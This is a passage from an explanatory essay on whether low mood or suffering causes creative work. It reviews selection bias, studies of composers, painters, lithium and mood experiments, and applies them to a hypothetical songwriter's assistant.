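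The negative link depends on how the two routes to fame combine. If a dramatic life instead doubled every artist's chance of fame, to 2% for ordinary work and 42% for excellent work, there would be 120 famous sufferers, 84 of them excellent. That is 70%, the same as for famous artists who didn't suffer, so the link within the famous group would disappear. If drama multiplied excellent artists' chances by more than ordinary artists', the link would be positive. In all of these cases sufferers are over-represented among the famous, which biases comparisons with the general public in the same direction. Jamison made such a comparison, and Andreasen's comparison of established writers with non-writers is open to the same bias.

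### Simonton's mad-genius paradox

Kaufman and Baer cite Ludwig among those who found more mental illness in the most eminent creators than in the merely very good. Humanistic psychologists, though, have long regarded creativity as a sign of good mental health. In *The Mad-Genius Paradox* (2014), Simonton argues that both can be right. People who create may be mentally healthier than people who don't, even if the most creative of them have a higher risk of mental illness than the less creative.

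The argument relies on Lotka's law, which describes how unequal creative output is. In its simplest form, the number of people who produce n works is proportional to 1/n². About 61% of creators then produce a single work, and only about 6% produce ten or more. Suppose that 20% of the general population have a mental illness, as do 15% of the creators with fewer than ten works and 40% of those with ten or more. The rate for all creators is

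0.94 × 15% + 0.06 × 40% = 16.5%

which is below 20%, even though the most productive creators have twice the ordinary rate. These percentages are invented. The argument proves that the two propositions are compatible, and it takes other evidence to show that either is true.

*The mad-genius controversy* (Simonton, 2015) tests the claim about the most eminent on 204 historic creators. It combines eminence scores from 1 to 100 with ratings of mental illness from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), taken from the psychiatrist Felix Post's *Creativity and Psychopathology* (1994), a study of 291 world-famous men. Across all 204 creators, the correlation between illness and eminence was close to zero (−0.07). Eminence rose with illness for writers and artists, but it was highest at mild illness for scientists, at moderate illness for composers, and closer to severe illness for thinkers. Composers are the group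 most like the songwriter, and Simonton's equation gives them an eminence of 12.8 with no illness, 21.7 at level 2 and 19.5 at level 3. But illness explains only 4% of the variation in eminence among the 50 composers, and a pattern that weak could easily be chance. The figures for writers and artists are 3% and 4%.

These scores also measure eminence rather than quality. If a dramatic life adds to a reputation, eminence will rise with suffering even when the work gets no better. But the sample leaves out everyone who never became famous, which would tend to weaken any real link between suffering and eminence. The data can't show which bias is larger.

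Early hardship may explain part of the pattern. Damian and Simonton studied 291 eminent African Americans, and Simonton's *Abstracts 400-599* gives the results. Mental illness was associated with greater eminence only among the artists, and the association weakened once they accounted for adversity such as poverty or the early death of a parent. Adversity was associated with greater eminence in both artists and scientists.

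Evidence for the other half of the paradox, that creative people are healthier than other people, is mixed. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *An Updated Evaluation of the Dichotomous Link Between Creativity and Mental Health*, review several meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. One, by Acar and colleagues, covered 26 studies and found a modest positive link between creativity and well-being. Another, by Taylor, found that creative people had more mood disorders than non-creative people, which contradicts Simonton's proposition. Taylor also found that people with mood disorders were no more creative than healthy controls. Selection could produce both of Taylor's results. If suffering helps people gain recognition, researchers who recruit recognised creators will find too many sufferers, while those who recruit patients will find nothing unusual about their creativity. Differences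 in how the studies measured creativity could also explain the results.

For the songwriter, the most relevant of these meta-analyses is by Baas and colleagues, who pooled 57 studies of people without a diagnosis. A higher risk of bipolar disorder was associated with more creativity, but depressive mood was associated with slightly less. Simonton, who defends the link between genius and madness, attributes it to cognitive disinhibition rather than sadness in *If You Think You're a Genius, You're Crazy* (2014). Cognitive disinhibition is a tendency to notice things that most people filter out as irrelevant. In his slides, he adds that outright mental disorder usually hinders creative work, and that a large proportion of creators have no symptoms.

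### Diaries and folders with things missing

A personal agent can run into the same kind of selection in its user's own records. Suppose again that mood has no effect on the songwriter's work and no hidden factor connects them, so that the songwriter writes well on 40 of 100 low days and 40 of 100 other days. The songwriter keeps a diary mainly for comfort, and makes an entry on every low day but on only one in five of the other days, regardless of how the writing went. The diary then has 120 entries, and 40 of the 48 that report good writing fall on low days.

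An assistant that started from the days of good writing, as a biographer starts from a famous person, would find that the songwriter was unhappy on 83% of them. But the songwriter was just as often unhappy on the days without good writing. Comparing how often good writing occurs on low days and on other days avoids the mistake of crediting the unhappiness. The diary records good writing on 40 of the 100 low days and 8 of the 20 other days, which is 40% in both cases.

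Rates can still mislead when days are missing from the diary. In the first section, the missing days were low and unsuccessful, which made low mood look helpful. Other gaps can make it look harmful. If the songwriter records every low day and every success, but only a quarter of the unsuccessful days when their mood wasn't low, the diary might show good writing on 40 of 100 low days (40%) and 40 of 55 other days (73%). Low mood would then appear to reduce the chance of good writing by 33 percentage points.

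If the assistant knew that a quarter of those fruitless days were recorded in the diary, it could count each of the 15 recorded days four times and recover the correct 40%. It usually won't know, because it can't tell why a diary page is blank or why a wristband's data has a gap.

A folder of finished songs can be even more misleading. Suppose the songwriter starts 100 songs in a low mood and 100 in other moods, and 40 in each group would be good if finished. The songwriter finishes all the songs started in other moods, but gives up on 40 of the 60 weak songs and 20 of the 40 good ones started in a low mood. The folder then holds 40 songs from low moods, half of them good, and 100 from other moods, 40% of them good. An assistant that judged by the average quality of the finished songs would favour low moods, although they had halved the number of good songs finished.

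Abandoned drafts would expose this error, so an assistant that can see them should count the songs a songwriter started as well as the ones they finished. But even drafts don't show the days when the songwriter felt too low to start anything, and an assistant would most need to know about those days before doing anything that could worsen someone's mood.

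## Composers' letters and painters' bereavements: the same shock, opposite answers

Studies of famous artists usually record whether a person ever suffered, but not whether the suffering came before the work. Two studies by economists instead follow the same artists over time to see what they produced after someone close to them died. Borowiecki, in *How Are You, My Dearest Mozart?* (2017), concludes that sadness led Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt to write more important works. Graddy and Lieberman, in *Death, Bereavement, and Creativity* (2018), found no evidence that bereavement made 48 painters more creative, and some evidence that it made their work less valuable. The second result goes against the belief that loss spurs people to create, which *Loss, Bereavement and Creativity* describes as conventional wisdom among grief researchers.

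### When the work causes the mood

Borowiecki gives three reasons why composing might make a composer unhappy. The pleasure of creating a piece ends when it is complete. Audiences may not appreciate a new work, a danger for composers so far ahead of the standards of their time. And success can make a composer a public figure whom critics attack. Any of these would be reverse causation, with the work causing the unhappiness, as when good writing exhausted the songwriter.

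Suppose a composer completes five important works in half of all years and three in the other half, and mood has no effect on the number. Each work lowers the composer's mood slightly, adding 0.1 to an index of negative emotion that would otherwise be 0.7. The index is then 1.2 in the five-work years and 1.0 in the three-work years. Because a difference of two works corresponds to a difference of 0.2 on the index, a regression of works on emotion gives a slope of ten works per point, even though raising the composer's index by a point would produce no extra works.

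In real letters, mood also varies for reasons unrelated to work, and this flattens the slope. If y is the number of works, c is the effect of each work on the index and e is everything else that moves the index, the slope is

c Var(y) / (c² Var(y) + Var(e))

Here Var(y) is 1 and c is 0.1. If e has a standard deviation of 1, which is close to the spread in the three composers' letters, the slope falls from 10 to about 0.10. That is still larger than the association Borowiecki found after adding controls, so a slight let-down after each work would be enough to produce one that large.

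Reverse causation can also hide a real effect. A well-received piece may cheer the composer up, making productive years look happier than they otherwise would. Borowiecki also suggests that composing may use up a composer's negative feelings. In his data, letters from more productive years did contain more positive words. Income could affect both mood and output, but good records of it survive only for Mozart between 1781 and 1791.

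### Using an outside event in place of an experiment

For the songwriter, the outside event that serves as an instrumental variable might be rain, provided that it affects the writing only through mood. Suppose that it rains on half of all days, as often during projects as at other times, and that rain raises the chance of a low mood by 20 percentage points. In version B of the diary, where low mood reduces the chance of good writing by 10 points, 200 days would give:

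| | Low-mood days | Good writing days |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 100 rainy days | 60 | 34 |
| 100 dry days | 40 | 36 |

Projects are equally common on rainy and dry days, so they can't explain the difference between the rows. Neither can reverse causation, since writing a good verse doesn't make it rain. Rain added 20 low days and removed 2 good ones:

(34 − 36) / (60 − 40) = −0.10

This recovers the true effect of minus 10 points, although the diary's tally showed plus 14. In version A, and for the songwriter whose good writing causes the low mood, both rows would show 40 good days, so the estimate would correctly be zero.

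The general formula divides the covariance of the instrument (z) and the outcome (y) by the covariance of the instrument and the supposed cause (x):

effect = Cov(z, y) / Cov(z, x)

The method fails if the event affects the outcome by another route. Suppose in version A, rain also keeps the songwriter at the desk, adding two good writing days per hundred. The rainy days now include 42 good ones and the dry days 40. Dividing 2 by 20 gives an apparent benefit of 10 points from low mood, even though low mood has no effect. The error is five times the size of rain's direct effect on writing because rain changes the mood on only a fifth of days.

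### Three composers and twelve deaths

Borowiecki used 1,432 letters in English translation: 299 by Mozart, 473 by Beethoven and 660 by Liszt. Software called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count searched each letter for 499 negative words and word stems, such as "grief" and "nervous". The index of negative emotion is the percentage of a letter's words that appear on this list, which averages about 1%. Borowiecki measured creativity by counting the compositions from each year that are listed in a 1978 dictionary of important works.

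The instrument was the unexpected death of a close relative in the twelve months before a letter was written. There were twelve such deaths. Mozart lost both parents and four young children, Beethoven lost both parents and a brother, and Liszt lost his father, a son and a daughter. Borowiecki argues that in this period illness struck almost at random and often killed quickly, whatever a family's status. Reverse causation is not a concern because composing music did not cause the deaths.

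The main results are below. If the method's assumptions hold, the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| | Estimate | Standard error |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Plain regression: works per point of negative emotion | 0.061 | 0.074 |
| Effect of a death on negative emotion | 0.865 | 0.235 |
| Instrumental estimate: works per point of negative emotion | 2.537 | 1.016 |

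All three estimates take account of the composer's age, permanent employment, touring, marriage, illness, the number of letters that year and the type of person the letter was for. They also allow each composer a different average. Borowiecki's figures imply that a composer wrote about 2.19 more important works after a death. Dividing this by the rise in negative emotion gives the instrumental estimate:

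2.19 / 0.865 ≈ 2.54

Borowiecki translates this into 0.25 extra works, or about 6%, for a rise of 0.1 in the index.

The instrumental estimate is about 40 times the plain one. Borowiecki argues that successful works improved the composers' mood and so hid the effect. Noise in the index could also contribute, because it pulls a plain regression towards zero. The index is certainly noisy. For example, the discussion-paper version of the study (Borowiecki, 2013) includes a letter in which the fifteen-year-old Mozart says he is well but his fingers "ache from writing". The letter scores 4.48, about four times his average, because three of its 67 words are on the negative list. But noise alone would explain the gap only if it made up about 98% of the variation in the index.

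### How much the twelve deaths can show

The study is less precise than its large number of letters suggests. *Mozart's Emotions and Creativity* (2022) introduces a bachelor's thesis from Ulm University in which Daniel Klinke replicated the study. Klinke found that the deaths explain just under 1% of the variation in negative emotion. Given the size of the effect and the spread of the index, this implies that only about 15 to 20 of the 1,432 letters date from the year after a death.

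Those letters aren't independent evidence about output either. The full set covers 113 composer-years, and letters by one composer in the same year share a single count of works. Researchers normally correct for this by clustering the standard errors, which treats such letters as partly repeating each other. Borowiecki's tables show no such correction. Klinke's code doesn't include one, and its results show a link between deaths and emotion of about the same strength (an F statistic of 14.49, compared with the 13.5 implied by Borowiecki's figures). Borowiecki therefore seems to have treated every letter as independent. If so, his standard errors are too small, and the main result would lose significance at the 5% level if its standard error were only about 28% larger.

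The estimate may also reflect timing, because five of Mozart's six bereavements fell between 1783 and 1789, when he was in Vienna and composing intensively. Borowiecki adjusts for age but uses one age curve for all three composers, so an unusually productive decade in Mozart's life could look like an effect of grief. When Borowiecki added controls for the decade and the city, the estimate fell by almost half, to 1.328, with a standard error of 0.780. He considers the finding robust because the estimate remains positive, but it is no longer significant at the 5% level.

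It is also unclear how many of Mozart's bereavements the calculation includes. The twelve-month periods after the six deaths cover more than five years, yet according to the summary statistics, only 5.4% of his life, or about two years, fell in such periods.

### Did the deaths affect the music only through emotion?

Klinke points out that with one instrument and one supposed cause, no statistical test can show whether the instrument works by another route. Borowiecki has to argue the point, and he concentrates on money, since a death could bring an inheritance or remove the family's main earner. He offers four pieces of evidence:

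- The composers' biographies give no indication of an inheritance.
- Leaving out the deaths of fathers, who were usually the main earners, raises the estimate slightly, to 2.916 (standard error 0.977).
- The composers did not write significantly more about money after a death.
- Mozart's recorded income did not change significantly after a death.

The check on fathers is the most useful, because it removes the deaths most likely to have changed the family's finances. The other two statistical checks are too imprecise to help much. The estimated increase in words about money was 0.204 (standard error 0.158), which is not significant but is twice the size of the decrease associated with having a permanent job. The income test relies on data from only eleven years of one man's life.

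Besides affecting a composer's money, a death could change how much time he had to compose. Borowiecki's biographical appendix describes how the teenage Liszt had to start teaching after his father died, and how Beethoven became guardian of his nine-year-old nephew after his brother died. Both changes probably took time away from composing, which would make the estimate too low. But a death could also lead to more composing for reasons other than sadness, since mourners may have fewer social engagements and so more time to work. Nobody can tell from the letters which effect was larger.

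The negative-emotion index may also rise after a death for reasons other than mood. Letters the composers wrote after a death were on average about 450 words longer and contained more words about death. Someone announcing a bereavement will use words like "grief" whatever their mood over the following year. Borowiecki reasonably treats the increase in words about death as a sign that the software works, but it is still unclear how much the index reflects a composer's feelings and how much it reflects the subject of the letter.

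Borowiecki goes on to identify sadness as the main emotion behind the extra works. Repeating the calculation for each emotion separately, he obtains 7.3 works per point of sadness, 12.2 per point of anger and 14.2 per point of anxiety. Only the figure for sadness comes close to significance (p = 0.052). But all three calculations use the same deaths and the same 2.19 extra works, divided by three different numbers:

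- sadness: 2.19 / 0.299 ≈ 7.3
- anger: 2.20 / 0.180 ≈ 12.2
- anxiety: 2.20 / 0.155 ≈ 14.2

Each calculation assumes that one emotion caused the whole increase and the other two had no effect. The estimate for sadness is the most precise because sadness rose most clearly after a death, but this is not evidence that sadness did more for the music than anger or anxiety. Separating their effects would require at least three outside events that affected the three emotions differently.

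### Painters after a bereavement

Graddy and Lieberman used an event study to find out whether creativity rises or falls during bereavement. An event study sorts observations by how long before or after an event they occurred, then compares those from soon after the event with the rest. The researchers collected the dates on which relatives and close friends of 33 French and 15 American artists died, and combined them with data on more than 15,000 paintings, including over 12,000 auction prices. They compared each artist's paintings with that artist's other work, so a famous painter's high prices could not distort the result.

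According to INFORMS's *Tortured artists torture their wallet* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, paintings made in the year after a death sold for about 35% less than the artist's other work in sales between 1972 and 2014. The drop was similar whether the artist had lost a parent, a sibling or a friend, and it typically did not last beyond that year. Paintings from that year were also less likely to be in any of five major museums, including the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Musée d'Orsay.

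The short duration of the fall supports the study. Artists tend to lose parents and friends as they get older, and their later work may sell for less for reasons unrelated to grief, but a gradual decline with age would not produce a dip that disappears after a year.

All versions of the study report a fall, but its size is less certain because the estimate changed as the study developed. Hyperallergic's *Famous Painters Did Not Do Their Best Work While Grieving, Study Says* covers an early version and reports a fall of 50% in the year after a death. The 2015 working paper, Graddy's *Death, Bereavement, and Creativity*, uses only the Metropolitan Museum's collection and reports a fall of over one-third across two years. The abstract of the published version is more cautious than the press release, reporting only "some evidence" of lower prices in the first year.

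Price is an imperfect measure of quality because it also depends on a painting's size and subject and on buyers' tastes. A bereaved artist might paint smaller or gloomier pictures that are just as good but sell for less. Prices could also be lower because museums acquired the best paintings from periods of mourning, leaving only the weaker ones for auction. Museums hold fewer of these paintings than expected, which counts against this explanation. But curators and buyers may share tastes, so prices and museum holdings aren't fully independent measures.

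The records of deaths are incomplete too. Hyperallergic's *"Tortured" Artists Are Actually Less Creative, Study Suggests* notes the researchers' warning that biographies don't report every death. If the omissions were random, some paintings made in mourning would count as ordinary work, and the true fall would be larger than the estimate. But they may not be random, because biographers have more reason to mention a death when it seems to explain a change in the artist's work. *Sad but true* (Corbett, 2015) recalls the best-known story of this kind, in which the suicide of his friend Carlos Casagemas set off Picasso's Blue Period. An average over 48 artists is compatible with a few such cases, but the study gives no reason to expect them.

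Graddy and Lieberman explain their result by saying that grief interrupts "flow", the psychological term for complete absorption in a task. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from prices. Their result also concerns losses in adulthood. In Pacific Standard's *Contrary to Cliché, Misery May Inhibit Creativity*, they accept that geniuses were more likely than other people to have lost a parent when young. A childhood loss could shape an artist's personality or ambitions over many years, which is a separate question from how well the artist paints in the months after a death.

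### Whether both results can be right

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things.

| | Borowiecki | Graddy and Lieberman |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Artists | 3 composers | 48 painters |
| Measure of the work | Number of important works per year | Auction price and presence in major museums |
| Result after a death | About 2.2 more important works | About 35% lower prices, fewer paintings in museums |
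| Measure of mood | Negative words in letters | None |

Suppose a painter normally produces 20 paintings a year, 5 of them good enough for a museum. After a death, the painter works constantly and produces 40, of which 7 are good enough. A study like Borowiecki's would show a 40% rise in important works. But the share good enough for a museum has fallen from 25% to 17.5%, and the average price would probably fall too, as in Graddy and Lieberman's study. This is only a possibility, since neither study shows that bereaved painters painted more. Composers may also respond differently from painters.

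The studies also estimate different effects. Graddy and Lieberman estimate how a death changes an artist's work by any route, including grief, lost time and family duties. Borowiecki's equivalent estimate is the 2.19 extra works. He then divides it by the change in emotion, which requires assuming that the death affected the music only through emotion. Graddy and Lieberman don't need that assumption, but they can't attribute the fall in prices to sadness.

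The painters' study is stronger because it covers many more artists and its two measures of quality agree. It supports the conclusion that these painters' work was, on average, less valued when they had recently lost someone. Borowiecki shows that three exceptional composers kept producing important music after bereavement, and perhaps that they produced more of it. His data are too limited to establish that sadness was the cause, or that each point of negative emotion adds 2.5 works.

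Neither result would justify the songwriter's assistant playing sad music at breakfast. A death nearly doubled the composers' negative-emotion index, so Borowiecki's figure for a rise of 0.1 assumes that a small change in mood has a proportionally small effect of the same kind. The assistant would cause an ordinary low mood rather than grief, so laboratory experiments that change people's mood are a closer comparison.

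The assistant could try the instrumental method on the songwriter's own diary, using rain or some other outside event, but it would probably not have enough data. In the example above, the estimate from 200 days has a standard error of about 34 percentage points, so the assistant could not distinguish an effect of minus 10 points from zero or from a large benefit. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 9,100 days, or 25 years, even if rain affected the writing in no other way.

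## Experiments and treatments that changed people's mood

A psychologist who wants to know whether low mood helps people create can toss a coin to decide who watches a sad film. The groups can then differ only by chance in talent, family or how many people are deep in a project. The film also comes before the creative task, so the task can't have caused the mood. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1980s. They typically show a film clip, play music or hand out a small gift, then set a short task such as thinking of unusual word associations.

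Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad (2008) pooled 102 results in *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research*. People in a positive mood were more creative than people in a neutral one, with a correlation of 0.15. Energetic moods such as happiness helped more than calm ones. Creativity did not differ significantly between negative and neutral moods (−0.03) or between positive and negative moods (0.04). Sadness, the mood closest to the songwriter's, was not associated with creativity, while fear and anxiety were associated with lower creativity.

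These effects are small. To apply them to the songwriter, suppose that the quality of a day's writing follows a bell curve, that the best 40% of days count as good, and that the laboratory effects carry over unchanged. A permanently positive mood would then raise the number of good days in 200 from 80 (40%) to 104 (52%), the same number the assistant projected for sadness. A permanently negative mood would lower it to about 75, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

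The three correlations don't fit together well. If positive moods beat neutral ones by 0.15 and negative moods trail neutral ones by 0.03, positive moods should beat negative ones by about 0.18, not 0.04. The figures don't have to add up, because each comparison can come from different experiments. But the mismatch is a reason not to make the opposite mistake of cheering the songwriter up and counting on 24 extra days of good writing. Negative moods did not score higher in any of the comparisons.

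An average near zero could still hide a benefit from some unpleasant moods. In *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link*, De Dreu, Baas and Nijstad (2008) propose that moods that rouse people to action, such as anger, fear and happiness, help creativity more than calm or sadness. In their model, unpleasant arousing moods can lead to original ideas by making people more persistent, and pleasant ones by making them more flexible. Four experiments with tasks such as brainstorming supported the model, although the pooled results link fear and anxiety to lower creativity. Even if the model is right, it doesn't support a melancholy playlist, which would make the songwriter sad rather than angry.

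### Rejection before a ten-minute collage

In one experiment, an unpleasant experience led to more creative work. Akinola and Mendes, in *The Dark Side of Creativity* (2008), recruited 96 adults aged 18 to 25 through newspaper advertisements in Boston. Each gave an eight-minute speech in a mock job interview and then answered questions for five minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group faced two interviewers who frowned, shook their heads and told them to be clearer, another faced interviewers who smiled and praised them, and a control group spoke alone in a room.

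Everyone then had ten minutes to make a collage from glue, glitter and 54 pieces of felt and paper. Eight artists rated the collages on 21 qualities by marking points on an 18-millimetre line, and the researchers averaged 15 of these ratings into a creativity score.

| | Rejection | Praise | Speech alone |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Creativity of the collage | 9.4 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Negative minus positive emotion | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.4 |

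The rejected group scored significantly higher than both other groups. It outscored the control group by about half a standard deviation, a much larger effect than any in the meta-analysis. The estimate is rough because the study had so few participants, and the results are compatible with a true difference between about 0.2 and 1.8 points.

The emotion scores suggest that the rejected participants were not very unhappy. They scored −1.1 on a scale from −4 to 4, which means that they still reported more positive than negative emotion. Rejection made them 0.3 points less cheerful than the control group.

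Akinola and Mendes also tested whether some people were more vulnerable. Before the speech, they took saliva samples and measured DHEAS, an adrenal hormone that tends to be low in people with depression. Among the rejected participants, those with less of the hormone became more upset, and their collages were more creative (the correlation between hormone and creativity was −0.51). The other two groups showed no such pattern. Akinola and Mendes conclude that rejection increased creativity by causing negative emotion, especially in vulnerable people.

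Because the experiment randomly assigned people to face rejection, it is good evidence that rejection led to better collages. It is much weaker evidence that unhappiness did, because it did not randomly assign hormone levels or how upset people became. Someone who cares a lot about other people's opinions might be more upset by the interview and also try harder with the collage. Distress and creativity would then be correlated within the rejected group even if distress did nothing to improve the work.

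Akinola and Mendes considered whether rejected participants had simply worked harder. As a rough measure of effort, they calculated the share of cardboard each collage left bare. It was nearly the same in all three groups, between 60.8% and 62.2%. They accept that this doesn't conclusively rule out effort.

The praised group made the least creative collages, though the difference from the control group was not significant. The meta-analysis suggests that praise should have helped if mood alone explained the results. Akinola and Mendes cite a theory that could explain this, in which people take a good mood as a sign that they have done enough and a bad mood as a sign that they need to do more. On that account, criticism helps because it seems to call for more effort, whereas a sad song at breakfast contains no criticism to respond to.

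### Artists who took lithium

Psychiatrists prescribe lithium to prevent the manic and depressive episodes of bipolar disorder. If artists with the disorder owe their work to those episodes, successful treatment should reduce their output. *Artistic Productivity and Lithium Prophylaxis in Manic-Depressive Illness* (Schou, 1979) reports on 24 artists whose relapses lithium had prevented or made much milder. Twelve said they had become more productive, six noticed no change and six said they had become less productive.

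This is evidence against the idea that treatment usually ruins an artist, but it can't show that lithium helps. The study had no comparison group of untreated artists, whose output might also have risen over the years. The artists reported their own impressions, and people who feel better may remember their work more favorably. The 12 to 6 split could also be due to chance. If lithium had no effect on productivity and each of the 18 artists who noticed a change was equally likely to report a rise or a fall, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

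Schou's sample also has a selection problem, since it consists of people for whom the treatment had worked. It would leave out artists who stopped taking lithium because they had run out of ideas. If twelve such artists had been included, the share reporting higher productivity would have been a third (12 of 36) instead of a half (12 of 24).

A small 1986 study points in the other direction. Shaw and colleagues reported that patients with bipolar disorder produced fewer responses in word-association tests when they took lithium for two weeks, and more when they stopped. The researchers suggested that lithium might reduce creative productivity in patients who depend on mood swings for inspiration and energy. But listing word associations is very different from writing a song. Lithium can also slow people's thinking directly, so stopping it could improve their test performance even if their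 mood didn't change.

Both results could be right. Suppose an artist who doesn't take lithium writes ten songs a month when well but loses five months of every year to illness, and so writes 70 songs a year. If lithium cut this to eight songs a month but kept the artist well all year, the total would be 96. A two-week test would show the drop of two songs a month but not the five extra months of work. It also would not show the main danger of stopping lithium, which is that the illness may return.

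Lithium suppresses mania as well as depression, so its effect on artists' work is weak evidence about sadness in particular. An artist whose output fell on lithium might have been missing the energy of mania.

### Office workers' diaries

Unlike laboratory experiments and drug studies, a 2005 study by management researchers at Harvard and three other American universities followed people's ordinary moods at work. The participants were 222 employees of seven companies, working on projects that called for new ideas, such as an ultra-strong fibre. At the end of each working day, for an average of 19 weeks, they rated their mood and described an event from the day. Coders who didn't know the employees searched the 11,471 entries for signs of creative thought, such as a new idea or an unusual solution to a problem.

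Better moods went with more creative thought on the same day, and with slightly more on the next day, even after the researchers accounted for the next day's mood. There was weak evidence of a link two days later and none after three. Creative thought on one day did not predict mood on any of the next three. Sadness, anger and fear all went with less creative thought on the same day.

The researchers also tested whether ideas come as a low mood lifts. Some psychologists believe they do, and this would fit what Jamison's British artists said about their own work. On 1,527 occasions an employee's mood was below the midpoint of the scale one day and higher the next, but these recoveries had no link with creative thought.

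The order of events makes reverse causation less likely, but it doesn't rule out confounding, because nobody assigned the moods. A project that is going well could make someone cheerful on Monday and give them a good idea on Tuesday. This is more of a concern because the mood ratings included satisfaction with the team and how the day's events had affected the person's feelings about the project. The statistical model also doesn't fully separate day-to-day changes within a person from differences between cheerful and gloomy employees. The link is also tiny. An increase of one standard deviation in mood went with an increase of 0.04 standard deviations in creative thought that day and 0.02 the next.

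In the diaries, only 71 of the 364 descriptions of creative thought mentioned an immediate emotional reaction, but 61 of those reactions were positive, mostly joy, pride or relief. *The Creative Life* (Smith, Pickering and Bhattacharya, 2022), a diary study of creative people, also associates creative activity with positive emotion. This doesn't fit the explanation that good writing exhausts the songwriter and lowers their mood that evening. In another 20 entries, employees described how they felt after someone else responded to their idea. In 16 of these the feeling was negative, most often anger, because the other person had rejected or ignored the idea. The diary evidence fits Borowiecki's worry about unappreciative audiences better.

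### Why "lower the user's mood" is not one intervention

A sad film, a hostile interview, a death in the family or stopping a medication can lower someone's mood. But the film also takes up an evening, the interview contains criticism, the death brings duties, and stopping the medication ends its side effects. Studies of these events therefore don't measure the effect of low mood alone.

Hernán and Taubman (2008) made this argument about body weight in *Does obesity shorten life?*, objecting to studies that estimate how many deaths obesity causes. People can reach the same weight through exercise or liposuction, and their risk of dying may depend on which they used. A study that records only weight doesn't show how each person reached it. Hernán and Taubman therefore consider it too vague to ask what would happen if everyone had a certain weight without specifying how they would reach it.

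The technical name for the condition that fails is consistency. It requires that

Y = Y(x) whenever X = x

Here Y is the outcome a person actually had, and Y(x) is the outcome the same person would have had if someone had set the supposed cause to x. The two can differ when x has several versions, because researchers are then comparing different treatments under the same label, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2026) explains. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within three months, others continue, and some add other food, so the effect of starting on a baby's weight depends on what the mother does afterwards.

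The earlier calculations for the songwriter ignored the side effects of the assistant's actions. This one includes them and uses version B, in which the songwriter writes well on 40% of days without a low mood, and a low mood reduces that share by 10 percentage points. Suppose the assistant has four ways to lower the songwriter's mood, with these invented side effects.

| Method | Effect of low mood | Side effect | Days of good writing |
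| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Sad music | −10 | None | 30% |
| A sad film | −10 | −5 (two hours lost) | 25% |
| A cancelled dinner | −10 | +15 (three hours gained) | 45% |
| Harsh criticism of a song | −10 | +10 (more effort) | 40% |

The diary would record a low mood in all four cases, but the share of good days ranges from 25% to 45%. When a dinner is cancelled, the low mood reduces the share of good days, but the free time raises it by more. An assistant that had used only cancelled dinners would therefore conclude that low mood adds 5 points. If the songwriter had been glad of the free evening, 55% of those days would have been good. Akinola and Mendes's experiment could have a similar explanation, with extra effort in place of extra time.

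Pearl disagrees with Hernán and Taubman's conclusion. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) argues that do(x), which sets one variable and leaves everything else alone, never referred to a practical method. Air pressure in a tyre affects how bumpy a ride is, even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, volume or amount of air. Pearl suggests a separate operator, do_a(x), for the effect of a particular method a. In the table, do(low) gives 30% and the four versions of do_a(low) give 30%, 25%, 45% and 40%.

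*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* also objects that Hernán and Taubman's view would limit epidemiologists to studying interventions. If states such as obesity and high blood pressure couldn't count as causes, epidemiologists would have to give up much of what has made their field successful.

Pearl is right that the neutral question is worth asking. In his example, someone offers to sell you a drug proven to reduce obesity, but you know that obesity has no effect on anything you care about, so you should turn it down. In Version A, the songwriter has the same reason to refuse a plan if the assistant's only argument for it is that it lowers the mood. But an assistant can only use playlists, calendars and messages, and to choose among them it needs to know what each one does, including its side effects. For that decision, Hernán and Taubman's demand is right, and the assistant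 should have to name the action before it predicts the result.

### From ten minutes to several months

*The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists* points out that the usual tasks in mood experiments ask people for as many answers as they can think of, so the scores mostly reflect quantity. It argues that negative moods may be more helpful when judges rate a finished product, as in the collage experiment. This is a fair criticism of using the meta-analysis as evidence about songs, since a songwriter needs one good chorus more than many ideas for one. But the claim about negative moods relies heavily on the collage experiment and on research linking mood disorders to creative achievement, which has the confounding and selection problems described earlier.

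Making a collage in ten minutes also leaves out most of what a songwriter does. The participants, who had answered a newspaper advertisement, didn't have to choose a project, rewrite a weak section or return to it the next morning. They also faced rejection only once, from strangers, and someone who tries harder after one harsh interview may well give up after fifty.

The experiments also largely remove the choice of whether to work at all. Akinola and Mendes's participants were in a laboratory with the materials in front of them, and only two of the 96 made no collage. One of those two left after the speech and the questions. A discouraged songwriter can stop working in the same way on any day. If criticism raises the chance that a writing session goes well from 40% to 50%, but leads the songwriter to skip three sessions in ten, the share of planned sessions that go well falls from 40% to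 35% (0.7 × 50%). An experiment that examined only completed sessions would show a gain of 10 percentage points.

The laboratory studies give the best evidence on cause and effect, but only over a few minutes. The diaries and the lithium study cover real work over longer periods but leave the causes uncertain. Researchers could test causes over a longer period, without making anyone miserable, by recruiting songwriters who are already unhappy. They could randomly assign half to start an effective treatment now and half to start in six months, then count the good songs each group finishes. The treatment might affect songwriting in ways other than by improving mood, but the trial would show whether people finish fewer good songs when they recover.

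## Health assistants that explain wearable and mood data

The research on mood and creativity gives an assistant no good reason to make a songwriter unhappy. But an assistant may never consult that research, because it can base an explanation on the songwriter's own records. People already give such records to commercial products. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health-related questions each week. Since July 2026, adults in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and their Apple Health data, which can include sleep, activity and workouts. ChatGPT can then use this information in any conversation, but it asks permission each time unless the user chooses to always allow access.

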